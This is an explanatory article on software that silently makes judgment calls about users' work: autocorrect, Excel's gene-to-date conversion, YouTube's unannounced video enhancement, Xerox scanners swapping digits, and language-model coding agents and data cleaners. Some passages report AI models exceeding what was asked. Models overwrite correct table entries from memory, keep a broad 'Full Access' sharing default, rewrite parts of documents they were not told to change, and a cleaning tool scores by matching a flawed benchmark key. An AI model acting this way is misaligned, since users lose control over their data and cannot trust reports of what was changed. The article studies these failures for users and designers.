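# Silent judgment calls by AI in professional software

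## What counts as a silent judgment call

A silent judgment call is a decision that software makes about a user's work without telling them, when more than one answer was reasonable. Autocorrect is an everyday example. In The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024), a spokesman for the campaign of the same name said that autocorrect changes the names of two of the campaign's collaborators, Dhruti and Rashmi, to Dorito and Sashimi. The software could treat "Dhruti" as a typing mistake or as a name missing from its dictionary. It treats it as a mistake, and a colleague called Dhruti gets a message addressed to "Dorito".

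Professional software makes the same kind of decision. A dictation program decides which word a speaker meant, a camera app what a blurred patch shows, a mastering service how loud a song should be, and a coding assistant what a user meant by an incomplete request. Often nobody at the user's firm chose to have the feature. According to an article from the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body for in-house lawyers, Microsoft Word, Gmail and Adobe Acrobat now have AI assistants that in many cases are switched on by default.

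### Judgment calls, bugs and mechanical operations

Saving a file is a mechanical operation because only one result is correct for a given file name and contents. If a save command drops the last page, its maker will agree that this is a bug. With a judgment call, sensible people could want different results, and the maker can often defend the one the software produced. A maker can fix a bug permanently, but better guessing only makes bad judgment calls rarer, because some users will always have meant something else.

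Whether an action requires judgment depends on the details. Saving a file is no longer mechanical when a file of the same name already exists, because overwriting the old file and keeping the two files are both reasonable. Most programs then stop and ask the user.

A more exact test exists for code written by language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls a choice in generated code an "implicit assumption" if the user's request does not state it, the code behaves as though it were true, and at least one alternative would also have satisfied the request but produced code that behaves differently on at least one input the request allows. A variable's name fails this test because changing it affects nothing a user could observe. The test also works well for other software, where a choice counts if the user did not specify it, the result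 depends on it, and another acceptable choice would have changed the result.

A choice can meet Wu's conditions without being sensible. In one of Wu's examples, a user asks for a login system, and a typical model response hashes the stored passwords with MD5, an old and weak method. The request didn't specify a method and sound options such as bcrypt existed, so the model had a judgment to make and made it badly. A security reviewer would call this a bug, with some justification, but it still counts as a silent judgment call because the code runs, passes its functional tests and gives no sign that there was a choice to make.

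### Four kinds of silence

A decision can be silent in four ways. It is *unannounced* if the software does not tell the user at the time that it made a choice, *unasked* if the software does not ask the user beforehand, *unrecorded* if nothing in the file or a log shows the choice afterwards, and *irreversible* if the user cannot get the alternative back. The missing announcement is central to the definition. The other three make the silence worse, and each can occur without the others. Autocorrect does not ask, but a user who notices the change can usually reverse it in a second. An automatic edit made with tracked changes on may also be unasked, but the user can see it, find it again a month later and reject it.

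YouTube's treatment of some short videos in 2025 had several of these features. The company had been sharpening and cleaning up selected Shorts, its brief vertical videos, after their creators uploaded them. According to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*, the musician Rick Beato noticed that a clip of his interview with a guitarist looked as if it had been filtered, and other creators then found similar changes in their work. YouTube had neither asked nor told them, so the public saw versions they had not approved. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) relays a BBC finding that the differences were often hard to spot without a side-by-side comparison. The YouTuber Rhett Shull demonstrated them by comparing the YouTube and Instagram copies of the same video.

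Creators and viewers have different ways to reverse YouTube's enhancements. After weeks of complaints, YouTube promised an opt-out, and its help page, *Video & audio quality enhancements*, now explains how creators can switch off visual and audio enhancement. That setting applies only to future uploads, so creators cannot use it to undo changes to videos they have already published. Viewers can return any video that YouTube has enlarged to its original resolution, but only on their own screens.

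The help page is also an example of an announcement that does not surface a decision. Surfacing means showing the user that a decision was made, what it was, and how to change it. A creator who reads the page learns that YouTube "may automatically apply" enhancements and that it does not apply them to every video. The creator still cannot tell whether YouTube altered a particular upload, or how.

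### Visible output with unstated choices

Code completion falls between open and silent judgment calls. As a programmer types, the editor proposes the next few lines, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. The programmer can see the whole suggestion, but the editor doesn't point out the choices made within it.

In an example from Wu, OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to find two numbers in a list of whole numbers that add up to a target. In its seven lines of code, GPT-4o made four choices that the request left open. The function returns the positions of the two numbers instead of the numbers themselves. If several pairs would work, it returns the first it finds. If no pair exists, it returns an empty list instead of raising an error. It also uses extra memory to run faster. A programmer who expected the numbers themselves may not notice the difference for some time, because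 positions are also whole numbers.

The code shows everything the model chose, and the programmer can change any line of it, but it doesn't show the alternatives. If the code returns an empty list, the programmer has to think of the alternative, returning an error, without help to notice that the model made a decision. A programmer who uses completion to save effort is not in the best position to do that.

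Such choices are common, at least when requests are ambiguous. Wu wrote deliberately ambiguous prompts for 180 programming tasks and counted 676 implicit assumptions in the resulting code, an average of 3.8 per task and never fewer than two. Because of the ambiguous prompts, this average is not a rate for ordinary programming. Most of the choices concerned routine matters such as which inputs the code accepts, which came up in 86% of the tasks. Security choices came up in only 3%, though Wu considers their stakes the highest.

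The stakes rise again when the model acts as well as writes. A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in a loop. The model proposes a command or a file edit, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. People give agents many underspecified instructions, which leave open something the agent must settle to act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists the operation, the object it applies to, and its scope as things an instruction may leave open. An agent told to "clean up the old servers" would have to settle at least the object and the scope.

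Software defaults often settle choices that an instruction leaves open. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer's ordinary programs, includes a test in which an agent running on GPT-4.1 was told to share some notes. The instruction left the level of access unclear, though it indicated that the user hardly knew the recipient. The agent kept the default, "Full Access", which was presumably not chosen with near-strangers in mind.

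Tools should sometimes fill a gap without asking, because people leave things out when they expect the listener to supply them. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents supply what users leave unsaid, includes a case in which a user says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. An agent that simply silences the phone follows the instruction but may block emergency contacts the user still wants to hear from. If an agent asked about every such detail, people would find it tiresome and stop using it.

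### Levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale to describe how much a machine decides. The right-hand column of this table applies that scale to silent judgment calls.

| Level | What the computer does | Does the user learn of the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user makes it |
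| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Yes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Only of the options that remain |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Only of the option suggested |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Only of the option suggested |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Yes, if the user is watching |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Yes, afterwards |
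| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Only by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Sometimes |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | No |

Levels 8 to 10 are silent in the plain sense. Level 8 covers more software than one might expect, because a change log informs only the users who open it. At level 9 the computer makes a second judgment call, which is whether to tell the user about the first. At levels 3 to 5 the user can see the final action, but the computer has already discarded options that the user never sees.

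The paper also separates four jobs that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be at a different level for each. Code completion is at level 5 for inserting text into the file, since nothing happens without the programmer's approval, but it is close to level 10 for deciding what the function should return when it finds no pair. The same split can occur with coding agents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* describes approval modes ranging from confirming every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy. A user who picks the strictest mode approves each command but may never learn of the assumptions that led the model to propose it.

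Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong and the user could have found that out. A programmer who accepts seven lines without reading them has over-relied on the tool. It is much harder to say this of someone whose tool changed the work at level 10 and kept no record, however bad the outcome, because that person may have had no way to discover the error.

### How a tool guesses what the user meant

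Behind many silent judgment calls lies the same piece of probability theory, Bayes' rule. Applied to a user's intention, it runs:

P(meaning | input) ∝ P(input | meaning) × P(meaning)

The left side is the probability that the user meant a certain thing, given the input the tool received. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood is the probability that someone with that meaning would have produced this input. The prior is the probability the system assigns to that meaning before it processes the input.

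Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the typo "acress" in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a chapter of their textbook. The likelihoods come from counts of real typing errors, and the prior is how often each word occurs in a collection of 404 million words of English. The textbook lists "acres" twice because either "s" could be the extra one, and the figures here add the two entries together. Each share in the last column is the word's product divided by the total for all the candidate words.

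| Intended word | Likelihood of typing "acress" | Prior | Product (billionths) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 | 37% |
| actress | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 | 35% |
| acres | 0.0000663 | 0.0000318 | 2.1 | 28% |

Three other candidates, "access", "caress" and "cress", together come to less than 1%. Mistyping "actress" as "acress" is about twelve times as likely as mistyping "across" that way, but "across" is a much more common word, which makes it the slightly more likely correction. On these figures, a program that replaced "acress" with "across" would be wrong nearly two times in three. The user would see a correctly spelled word and no sign that another was almost as likely. "Across" was wrong in the textbook's sentence, which described a "stellar and versatile" performer. With a prior that takes the neighbouring words into account, "actress" becomes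 roughly two thousand times as likely as "across".

A strong prior can also override clear input. "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. Given the typed phrase "two of thew", Jurafsky and Martin calculate that "the" is about 35 times as likely as "thew" to be the intended word, assuming people mistype one word in twenty. They point out that a lower error rate might change the answer. Reducing it to one word in a thousand, and scaling the probability of each typing slip to match, makes the program keep "thew". Whether a program keeps a correctly typed word can therefore depend on an estimate of how often people mistype, which the person typing never sees.

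When the input carries little information, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Suppose a smudged word could be either of two words, and the smudge is equally probable under both. The likelihoods cancel, so if the common word had a prior probability of 90% and the rare one 10%, those are still the probabilities after the system reads the smudge. A program that always picks the likelier word will then be right nine times in ten, and all its errors will affect people who meant the rare one. Modern neural networks do not usually compute the prior and the likelihood separately, but their errors follow much the same pattern.

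This is why professionals ask where a tool's expectations come from. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. They wanted to know what its designers had built it to do and what kind of data they had trained it on, which is close to asking for its prior.

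Jurafsky and Martin explain that a plain version of the spelling correction method overcorrects, replacing rare but correct words, including names, with more common ones. Careful systems therefore replace a word without asking only if their confidence in the correction exceeds their confidence in the original by a set margin, called a threshold. Below the threshold, the program can leave the word alone, or flag it and offer suggestions. A lower threshold corrects more mistakes but also changes more names that were spelled correctly.

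### Rules that nobody trained

Some software makes silent judgment calls without using probabilities or learning. A spreadsheet that reads certain entries as dates follows a rule a programmer wrote, and a spell checker looks names up in a list. According to campaigners cited by The Star, Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary treated 41% of the names given to children in England and Wales as "incorrect". Fixing this did not require a better model. Cambrian News reports that after a year of campaigning, Microsoft added hundreds of the missing names, including Seren and Osian.

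It makes little difference to people whose work has changed what kind of program changed it. During the Shorts affair, YouTube insisted that it had used "only" machine learning and not AI, but TechRadar observed that creators were more upset that the company had quietly altered their work at all. A fixed rule does have one advantage over a learned model. It treats the same entry the same way every time and its maker can publish it, which helps a user who already suspects that a rule was applied.

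## Autocorrect, and gene names that became dates

Phone autocorrect and spreadsheet date conversion both guess what a person meant from a few typed characters. Autocorrect uses a trained model that weighs probabilities, while Microsoft Excel uses a fixed rule. Biologists have known since at least 2004 that this rule turns some gene names into dates.

### How autocorrect replaces a word

Autocorrect on a phone works much as in the "acress" example. It considers how likely each possible slip and each possible word is, and replaces the typed letters only when a correction scores above a threshold. The probability of each word in that place comes from a language model, which has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow others.

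Apple changed autocorrect's language model in 2023, with the iPhone software iOS 17. According to MacRumors' *How to Use and Disable Autocorrect on iPhone*, Apple says the new model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and that it lets autocorrect adapt to each user's preferences and word choices. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, gave the example of the expletive that iPhones had been changing to "ducking", promising that "the keyboard will learn it too" (Fortune, 2023). The user's habits then become part of the prior, so autocorrect can choose a word that is rare in general writing if this person types it often.

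In *iOS 17 Dramatically Improves Autocorrect With Smarter Algorithms And Smarter UI*, the blogger bzamayo describes typing the slang word "wut" on an iPhone running iOS 16, which kept changing it to "wit". A slip was plausible because "u" and "i" are neighbours on the keyboard. iOS 17 left "wut" alone. The test, which bzamayo calls "very unscientific", can't show whether the new model assigns a higher probability to "wut" or Apple raised the threshold for corrections.

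Apple also changed how the phone shows a replacement. MacRumors' *iOS 17 Promises to Dramatically Improve iPhone's Autocorrect* (2023) reports that the phone briefly underlines a word it has corrected, and that tapping the word shows what the user originally typed. This comes close to fully disclosing the change, but someone who types quickly and sends the message may miss the underline, and the recipient never sees it. Still, the phone keeps the original letters while the underline lasts, which Excel does not do.

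### How a gene becomes a date

Excel stores a date as a specially formatted number that counts days from the start of 1900, so 2 September 2006 is 38,962. This lets people sort dates, subtract one from another and plot them on a chart. It also means Excel has to decide whether each new entry is text, a number or a date whenever someone types into an ordinary cell, pastes data or opens a plain text file. The researchers who later counted the gene errors gave everyday examples in The Conversation, such as a phone number losing its leading zero and "8/2" becoming a date.

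Biologists refer to genes by short codes called symbols. For many years, SEPT2 was the symbol for the gene septin 2. The table traces what would have happened to that symbol in Excel if a researcher had typed it in 2006.

| What happens | What Excel stores | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher types SEPT2 into an ordinary cell | The number 38,962, with a date format | 2-Sep |
| The researcher notices and changes the cell's format to text | 38962 | 38962 |
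| The researcher instead saves the workbook and reopens it | The number 38,962, with a date format | 2-Sep |
| The researcher instead saves the sheet as a CSV file, a plain text format | The characters "2-Sep" | 2-Sep |
| A colleague opens that CSV file in Excel in 2007 | The number 39,327, with a date format | 2-Sep |

When Excel converts a gene symbol such as SEPT2 to a date, it doesn't keep the original text, so changing the cell's format later can't restore it. Setting the cell to text, the natural repair, turns the date into a five-digit number that doesn't even look like a date. To keep the symbol, the researcher has to set the format to text before entering the data.

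Many researchers never type the gene symbols themselves. Analysis software writes a correct CSV file, and Excel converts the symbols when someone opens the file to look at it. The file on disk stays correct until that person saves it. The Verge pointed out in 2020 that one person's precautions are not enough, because a CSV file doesn't record cell formats. A scientist can set the column to text and export it correctly, but a colleague's copy of Excel can convert the symbols again.

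Excel converts some identifiers to floating-point numbers, the format computers use for very large or fractional values. RIKEN identifiers, which are codes for mouse genes, can contain an "E" between digits, and Excel treats the "E" as "times ten to the power of". It therefore converts 2310009E13 to 2,310,009 followed by thirteen zeros and displays it rounded to 2.31E+19. (The papers on the subject print 2.31E+13, but the exponent should be 19.) If someone then saves the sheet as a CSV file, the digits hidden by the rounding are lost.

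Excel compares each entry with patterns for dates and numbers, and converts it if one fits. The rule has no threshold and ignores neighbouring cells. Excel converts SEPT2 to a date even in a column with ten thousand other gene symbols, which any reader or decent language model would take as strong evidence that SEPT2 is a gene too.

The rule depends on the language of the user's computer, so two colleagues can open the same correct file and get different errors. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found the gene AGO2 converted to Aug-02, probably on a computer set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, where August is "agosto". They also found MEI1 as May-01, which fits Dutch, and TAMM41 as Jan-41, which fits Finnish.

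### Two counts of the damage

Mark Ziemann, a computational biologist, worked on both large scans. The earlier one, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016), covered Excel files that 18 journals had published alongside papers between 2005 and 2015. Scripts converted each sheet to plain text, treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows held at least five known gene symbols, and searched those columns for dates and floating-point numbers. The researchers then opened every suspect file themselves. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had errors. The team also checked Excel files in a public archive of gene data, where 228 of the 574 files with gene lists had errors.

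Abeysooriya and colleagues wanted to know whether the publicity had helped. They screened 166,139 genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Of the 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists, 3,436 (30.9%) had confirmed errors. That is about 2% of all the articles they screened.

Newspapers could easily have reported this as a rise from 20% to 31%, and the researchers themselves wrote in The Conversation that the problem was "actually getting worse". The two rates are not comparable, though, because the later scan differed in two ways:

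- It drew on 741 journals with gene lists, where the earlier one had used 18 chosen journals, mostly in genomics.
- It counted five-digit numbers as errors, which the earlier scripts had missed. These are the numbers that appear when someone changes a converted cell to text, and a check of 2,160 affected files found them in 15.7%.

The wider definition probably explains less than half of the gap. Reducing the later rate of 30.9% by 15.7% leaves about 26%, still well above 19.6%. This estimate is rough because the 15.7% refers to files and the 30.9% to papers, but it suggests that the choice of journals mattered too.

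The later scan's yearly figures are better for judging the trend because they all come from one method. The share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33% from 2014 to 2020, starting at 30.1% and ending at 31.4%. The number of affected papers rose from 282 to 698 because many more papers came with gene lists. The errors were about as common after 2016 as before, despite wide press coverage of the first scan.

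Both scans probably undercount the errors, since the scripts looked only for vertical lists. Ziemann and colleagues came across several errors in the first few lines of a file, where anyone who opened it should have seen them. Affected papers were more common in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Abeysooriya and colleagues found errors in 52 of the 118 *Nature* papers that had gene lists. They suggest that high-impact journals have more affected papers because they publish more and longer lists.

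### Does it matter?

The rule affects about 30 of some 44,000 human genes, and some scientists argue that errors on this scale hardly ever change a paper's conclusions. The researchers who ran the scans accept that a typical study's conclusions would hold, but they worry that if peer reviewers can miss a date in a column of genes, they can also miss less obvious errors.

The damage is greater for people who reuse the data. Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Gene Updater* that biologists often run gene lists through software that looks up which cell processes the genes belong to. The software doesn't recognise dates, so it leaves out the genes that were converted to them. The septins help cells divide, so a list that has lost them will understate any effect on cell division.

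Some of these dates can't be converted back to gene names with certainty. Among human genes, 2-Sep can only have been SEPT2. But Excel turned both MARCH1, which helps tag proteins with a marker molecule, and MARC1, which helps make nitric oxide, into 1 March. Someone with only the date has to look for another clue in the same row, such as a description of the gene. In 166 of the 987 faulty files from the 2016 scan, Ziemann and colleagues found no such clue.

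It would be harsh to call all of this over-reliance. Checking takes seconds, because sorting the column brings the converted entries to the top, but a person has to suspect a problem first. Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022) write in *The importance of being the HGNC* that people with lists of tens of thousands of genes often "had no idea the auto-correction was occurring".

### The profession changes its names

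According to its *Summer newsletter 2020*, the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the official names of human genes, had known for many years that Excel converted some gene symbols to dates. It first tried to publicise how to avoid the conversion, but gave up because it could not reach everyone who puts gene symbols into a spreadsheet. Work with a medical genetics project then showed how large the problem was in clinics. Researchers who had published on the affected genes had mixed views on renaming them, and the committee needed several rounds of consultation before it made the changes during 2019.

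SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, MARCH1 became MARCHF1, MARC1 became MTARC1 and DEC1 became DELEC1, and the rest of each family followed the same pattern. The committee reluctantly renamed 27 genes in all. In *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, Bruford, Braschi and colleagues made stable symbols a priority because doctors and patients, as well as researchers, now use them, but they allowed an exception for symbols that "affect data handling and retrieval".

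Many people asked why it was easier to rename human genes than to change Excel. Microsoft did not respond to The Verge's request for comment. Bruford said that genetics is a small part of Excel's use, so Microsoft had little incentive to change a feature that so many other people rely on. An article in The Conversation reports a similar general position from Microsoft, that the default settings suit most users most of the time.

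A new symbol protects everyone who uses it, on any version of Excel, even if they have never heard of the problem, while a setting protects only those who find it and switch it on. The committee had already failed to reach all the users, so renaming was the more reliable choice, even with Microsoft's full cooperation.

Renaming doesn't remove the old symbols from existing papers and datasets, and they are still used for many other species. Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded every gene name from a large database of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms into Excel and found that it converted 1,544 names, from 104 kinds of organism, to dates. The names that Excel converts only in Dutch or Finnish are also still in use.

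### What the default does for everyone else

The case for automatic conversion is strong in ordinary use. A shopkeeper who enters sales dates wants to sort them and add up the month's sales. If Excel stored every entry as text by default, millions of people would find that their sums didn't work. Microsoft warns on its help page that users may not be able to do arithmetic with numbers stored as text.

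But the argument is stronger for some conversions than for others. Most people who mean a date type something like 2/9 or 2 Sept, while the rule that catches genes applies only to letters and digits run together, as in JAN1. Whether that rule helps most users depends on how many of them type dates this way, which neither scan measured. Conversion also causes trouble outside genetics. Excel keeps only 15 digits of a number, so it replaces the last digit of a 16-digit card number with a zero.

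Other spreadsheet makers have made different choices. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone, while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, converted them. When Abeysooriya and colleagues repeated the test five years later, Google Sheets converted the names and LibreOffice left them alone. Excel converted them both times. LibreOffice's change makes it hard to argue that a spreadsheet needs the rule.

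Abeysooriya and colleagues complained that Excel gave no notice when it converted gene names to dates, and that users could not switch the conversion off. A software maker could address the first complaint without changing the default, for instance by marking conversions with something like the iPhone's underline.

### Microsoft adds a switch

In 2023, Microsoft let Excel users turn off some automatic conversions. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023) dates the general release to 19 October, after about a year of testing. Chirag Fifadra, a product manager on the Excel team, wrote that the company wanted to address customers' "frustration" with automatic conversion. Users can turn off four conversions separately: dropping leading zeros, cutting long numbers to 15 digits, reading an "E" between digits as a power of ten, and turning joined letters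 and numbers into dates. Another option makes Excel warn users when it is about to convert data in a CSV file and lets them open the file once without conversion.

The default itself has not moved, so all four conversions stay on until someone turns them off. Three other gaps remain:

- According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, Excel may still treat an entry with a space or hyphen, such as JAN-1, as a date. That leaves protein names such as Oct-4 exposed.
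- Fifadra lists as a known issue that the setting does not work while a macro, a small program inside a workbook, is running.
- With the conversion off, Excel stores the entry as text and may mark the cell with a green triangle and the error "Number stored as text". Excel thus flags some entries that it left alone, while a gene that it turned into a date gets no mark.

### Errors since the renaming

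Koh and colleagues looked at files that 11 journals published in June 2022, almost two years after the new naming guidelines. Of 81 files with gene symbols, 28 (34.6%) had date errors. The sample covers only one month, and 18 of the 28 files came from *Nature Communications*, so it is weak evidence about the trend, but it does show that renaming had not ended the problem by then. Using automated monthly scans by Ziemann's group, they also report roughly 50 to 100 affected articles a month. These figures predate Microsoft's switch, so they can't show whether it helped.

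Scientists still use Excel. *Unlocking the potential of PubMed Central supplementary data files* counted accession numbers, the codes that identify records in biological databases, in the files that accompany papers. In 2022 and 2023, more than 87% of those it found were in Excel files. GenomeSpot's *Gene name errors* (2021), a post on the Ziemann group's blog, predicts that ending the use of Excel for this work will take "generational change."

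### When a model does the cleaning

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced Clean Data, an AI feature in Excel for Windows that looks for columns mixing numbers with text. Microsoft's *Clean data in Excel* describes how it shows the problem on a suggestion card and helps the user convert the text cells to numbers. The user sees the proposal before anything changes, so this is not a silent judgment call. It could still work against the 2023 switch, which protects entries by storing them as text. For example, Clean Data would probably offer to convert a sample code such as 00123 if it were stored as text among ordinary numbers. Excel's AI assistant, Copilot, can change the workbook directly in its editing mode, although Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* also describes a mode that draws up a plan first.

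A language model can use the context that Excel's rule ignores, but what it learned in training can also influence its answers. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on repairing faulty tables. In one table of films, some cells held a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year in 91% of cases, but its accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers replaced the film titles and people's names with invented ones and left the year ranges unchanged. The model had apparently relied more on its memory of the films than on the table. Taking the middle year of each range would have given the correct answer in 167 of 190 cases.

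The same knowledge led models to overwrite values that they should have kept. Yang and colleagues gave models tables that assigned directors to well-known films, and counted how often a model replaced the assigned name with the one from the real credits. With ordinary instructions, the commercial models did this in 68% to 100% of cases. When the researchers told them to go by the evidence in the table, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that anyone can download, still made the change more than 60% of the time. The correction might help someone cleaning a table of real films, but if the table listed a little-known film with a famous title, the model would replace a correct entry, just as a spell checker changes an unusual name.

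Yang and colleagues also found old spreadsheet conversions in the answer key of Rayyan, a standard test for data-cleaning tools. The test uses a table of biomedical articles, and many of the values it counts as correct are converted dates and page numbers. One repair restored a journal's identification number to match the official record but earned no credit, because the key held the converted version. *TabClean* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write cleaning programs and reads every value as text to avoid unintended conversion. On Rayyan, however, 94% of the tool's credited repairs reproduced the date conversion in the key. Tuning a cleaning tool to score well on this test therefore trains it to repeat the spreadsheet's changes.

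## Documents altered while being copied or edited

A reader who sees 2-Sep in a column of gene symbols can tell that something went wrong. Some software alters documents without leaving such a clue. In 2013, Xerox office scanners were found to be replacing printed numbers with other numbers in the same typeface. In 2026, researchers at Microsoft reported that language models editing a document also changed parts they hadn't been asked to change. People who scan or edit a document expect most of it to stay the same, so they have little reason to check it.

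### How a scanner replaced one number with another

A scanned page is a grid of dots, and a file that records every dot is large. JBIG2, an image format designed for scanned text, allows much smaller files because the same characters recur all over a page. The computer scientist David Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, explains the method behind the Xerox files, which is called pattern matching:

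1. The software cuts the image of the page into small segments, such as single characters.
2. It compares the segments and groups those that look alike.
3. It stores one segment from each group and discards the rest.
4. For each place on the page, it notes which stored segment belongs there.
5. A program that opens the file pastes the stored segments into those places.

If a page has 200 copies of the letter "e", a JBIG2 file needs only one picture of it. The software has to judge how alike two segments must be before one can stand in for the other, and a lenient threshold gives smaller files but more wrong matches. JBIG2 also has a mode that avoids this problem by storing a small image of how each segment differs from its stand-in, which the viewing program uses to restore the original. Kriesel concludes that Xerox seems to have left this correction out.

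Kriesel found the fault on 24 July 2013, in the scan of a construction plan. Each room on the plan had a box giving its floor area, and the scan changed one room's area from 21.11 to 14.13 square metres. Three of the four digits differ, and a 1 does not look much like a 4, so the software is unlikely to have confused the digits one at a time. More probably it treated the whole label as one segment and matched it with another room's label. Kriesel later suggested that Xerox reduce the maximum segment size, which should make such swaps rarer.

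The result looks clean because every pasted segment is a sharp picture of real print from the same page. An over-compressed photograph turns blurry or blocky, so viewers can tell they shouldn't trust the details, but the wrong floor area had the right typeface, size and position. Kriesel had also switched off text recognition, the software that turns pictures of words into characters, so the error didn't come from a program misreading a number.

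Single digits changed too. In a table of costs, a 65 became an 85, complete with the notch on the left side that distinguishes a printed 8 from a 6. Small print makes such matches more likely. In a scan at 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point Arial, the type Kriesel used for a test page, is only about 14 dots tall, and the gap that separates a 6 from an 8 is just a few dots.

Both errors were found by luck. Someone noticed the floor area because a room plainly larger than its neighbour had the smaller number, and the 85 because costs in such tables usually run in ascending order. A dose or an invoice total often has no nearby figure to check it against. Scanning the page again was not a reliable test either, because one of the two models Kriesel tried on the plan, the WorkCentre 7535, made the same errors every time.

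### The dispute over the default settings

The affected machines had three quality settings: "normal", "higher" and "highest". Kriesel reported the fault to Xerox on 25 July and published it a week later, after neither the support lines nor visiting technicians could explain it. On 6 August he spoke to Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice-president, and Francis Tse, who designed imaging systems there. According to Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox*, they told him that the "normal" setting used JBIG2 and could substitute characters, and that Xerox had accepted this to keep files small. The other settings compressed files differently. The factory setting was "higher", so somebody at the firm with the construction plan must have changed it.

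On this account there was no bug. Xerox had let users trade accuracy for smaller files, attached a warning to that option, and shipped the machines with a safer default. The company said publicly on 7 August that "You will not see a character substitution issue" at the factory settings, which it defined as "higher" quality and at least 200 dots per inch.

Kriesel then scanned a page at "higher" quality and 300 dots per inch on a WorkCentre 7545, and the numbers still changed. Xerox got the same result on one of its own 7545s in the United States. Two days after publishing that finding, Kriesel reported altered numbers at "highest" as well, in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. The test page took up 21 kilobytes at "normal", 34 at "higher" and 67 at "highest", which confirmed that the machine was applying the settings. On 12 August, Xerox confirmed that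 an eight-year-old software bug could alter numbers at all three settings.

Xerox (2013) softened the promise in the next day's questions and answers, calling substitution "unlikely" at the default settings with "normal office documents". Xerox contrasted these with "stress documents", which combine features such as small fonts, stray dots and repeated scanning. Kriesel objected that the machines had altered characters that were small but perfectly readable on paper. Xerox's definition of normal documents also leaves out much ordinary work, since small print is common in construction plans and cost tables, where a wrong digit matters most.

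The same wrong number could therefore be a judgment call or a bug, depending on the setting. At "normal", Xerox had accepted some risk of substitution to keep files small, and a company that scans only newsletters might agree with that choice. At the other settings, nobody had made that decision, and Xerox did not defend the result. A person reading the scan could not have told whether a wrong number came from the judgment call or the bug.

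### Why the warning failed

The warning about the "normal" setting was a small notice on the administrator's settings page, and two more notices were in manuals of about 300 pages. Dastin and Tse apparently did not know how many customers used the setting without understanding it. Kriesel's article drew more than 200,000 visits within days, and readers around the world wrote that their machines did the same thing.

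The warning appeared only when an administrator adjusted the compression setting. Only administrators could change the default permanently, so one person might read the warning once while everyone else in the office scanned for years without seeing it. People who received the files were even less likely to learn about it. The setting's name also made the warning less effective, because "normal" suggests that it is good enough for ordinary use.

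The notice mentioned substitution only at the "normal" setting, so even an administrator who read it and switched to "higher" would still have got altered numbers, and would have had a reason to trust them. Xerox's support staff did not know about the notice. Kriesel wrote that if somebody had told the firm to change the setting, the first article would never have appeared.

In Kriesel's view, Xerox could either remove this kind of compression from its machines, or watermark every file scanned with it and make users dismiss a message each time. The watermark would at least reach people who receive the document, but neither it nor the message would show which numbers the software replaced. People would also soon learn to click away a message that appears at every scan.

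Xerox issued patches to remove pattern matching, the first on 22 August. Kriesel tested the patch before its release and found that it removed the feature completely. As with the renamed genes, nobody had to read a notice for the fix to work, but someone still had to install it. Xerox sold through many dealers and had no complete list of its customers, and Kriesel suspected that hundreds of thousands of machines remained unpatched.

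The patch could not repair old scans, because the software had discarded the original segments. Kriesel told Xerox that if he called a JBIG2 document incorrect, nobody could prove otherwise. By Kriesel's account, Tse agreed and called it "a probabilistic thing". Kriesel, who is not a lawyer, argued that such scans might have no legal value even if every number in them was right. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving, although the format can also store a page exactly.

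### Testing an edit by undoing it

Language models often lack tools for changing one passage at a time, so they edit a file by writing out the whole document again, including the parts that should stay the same. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper published in April, used a test called DELEGATE-52 to measure how much of a document survives this rewriting.

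Such a test would normally need a correct version of every edited document for comparison, and writing those by hand for dozens of professions would be slow and expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by having the model undo its own edits. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. They first tell the model to split the ledger into one file for each category of expense, then tell it in a fresh session to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

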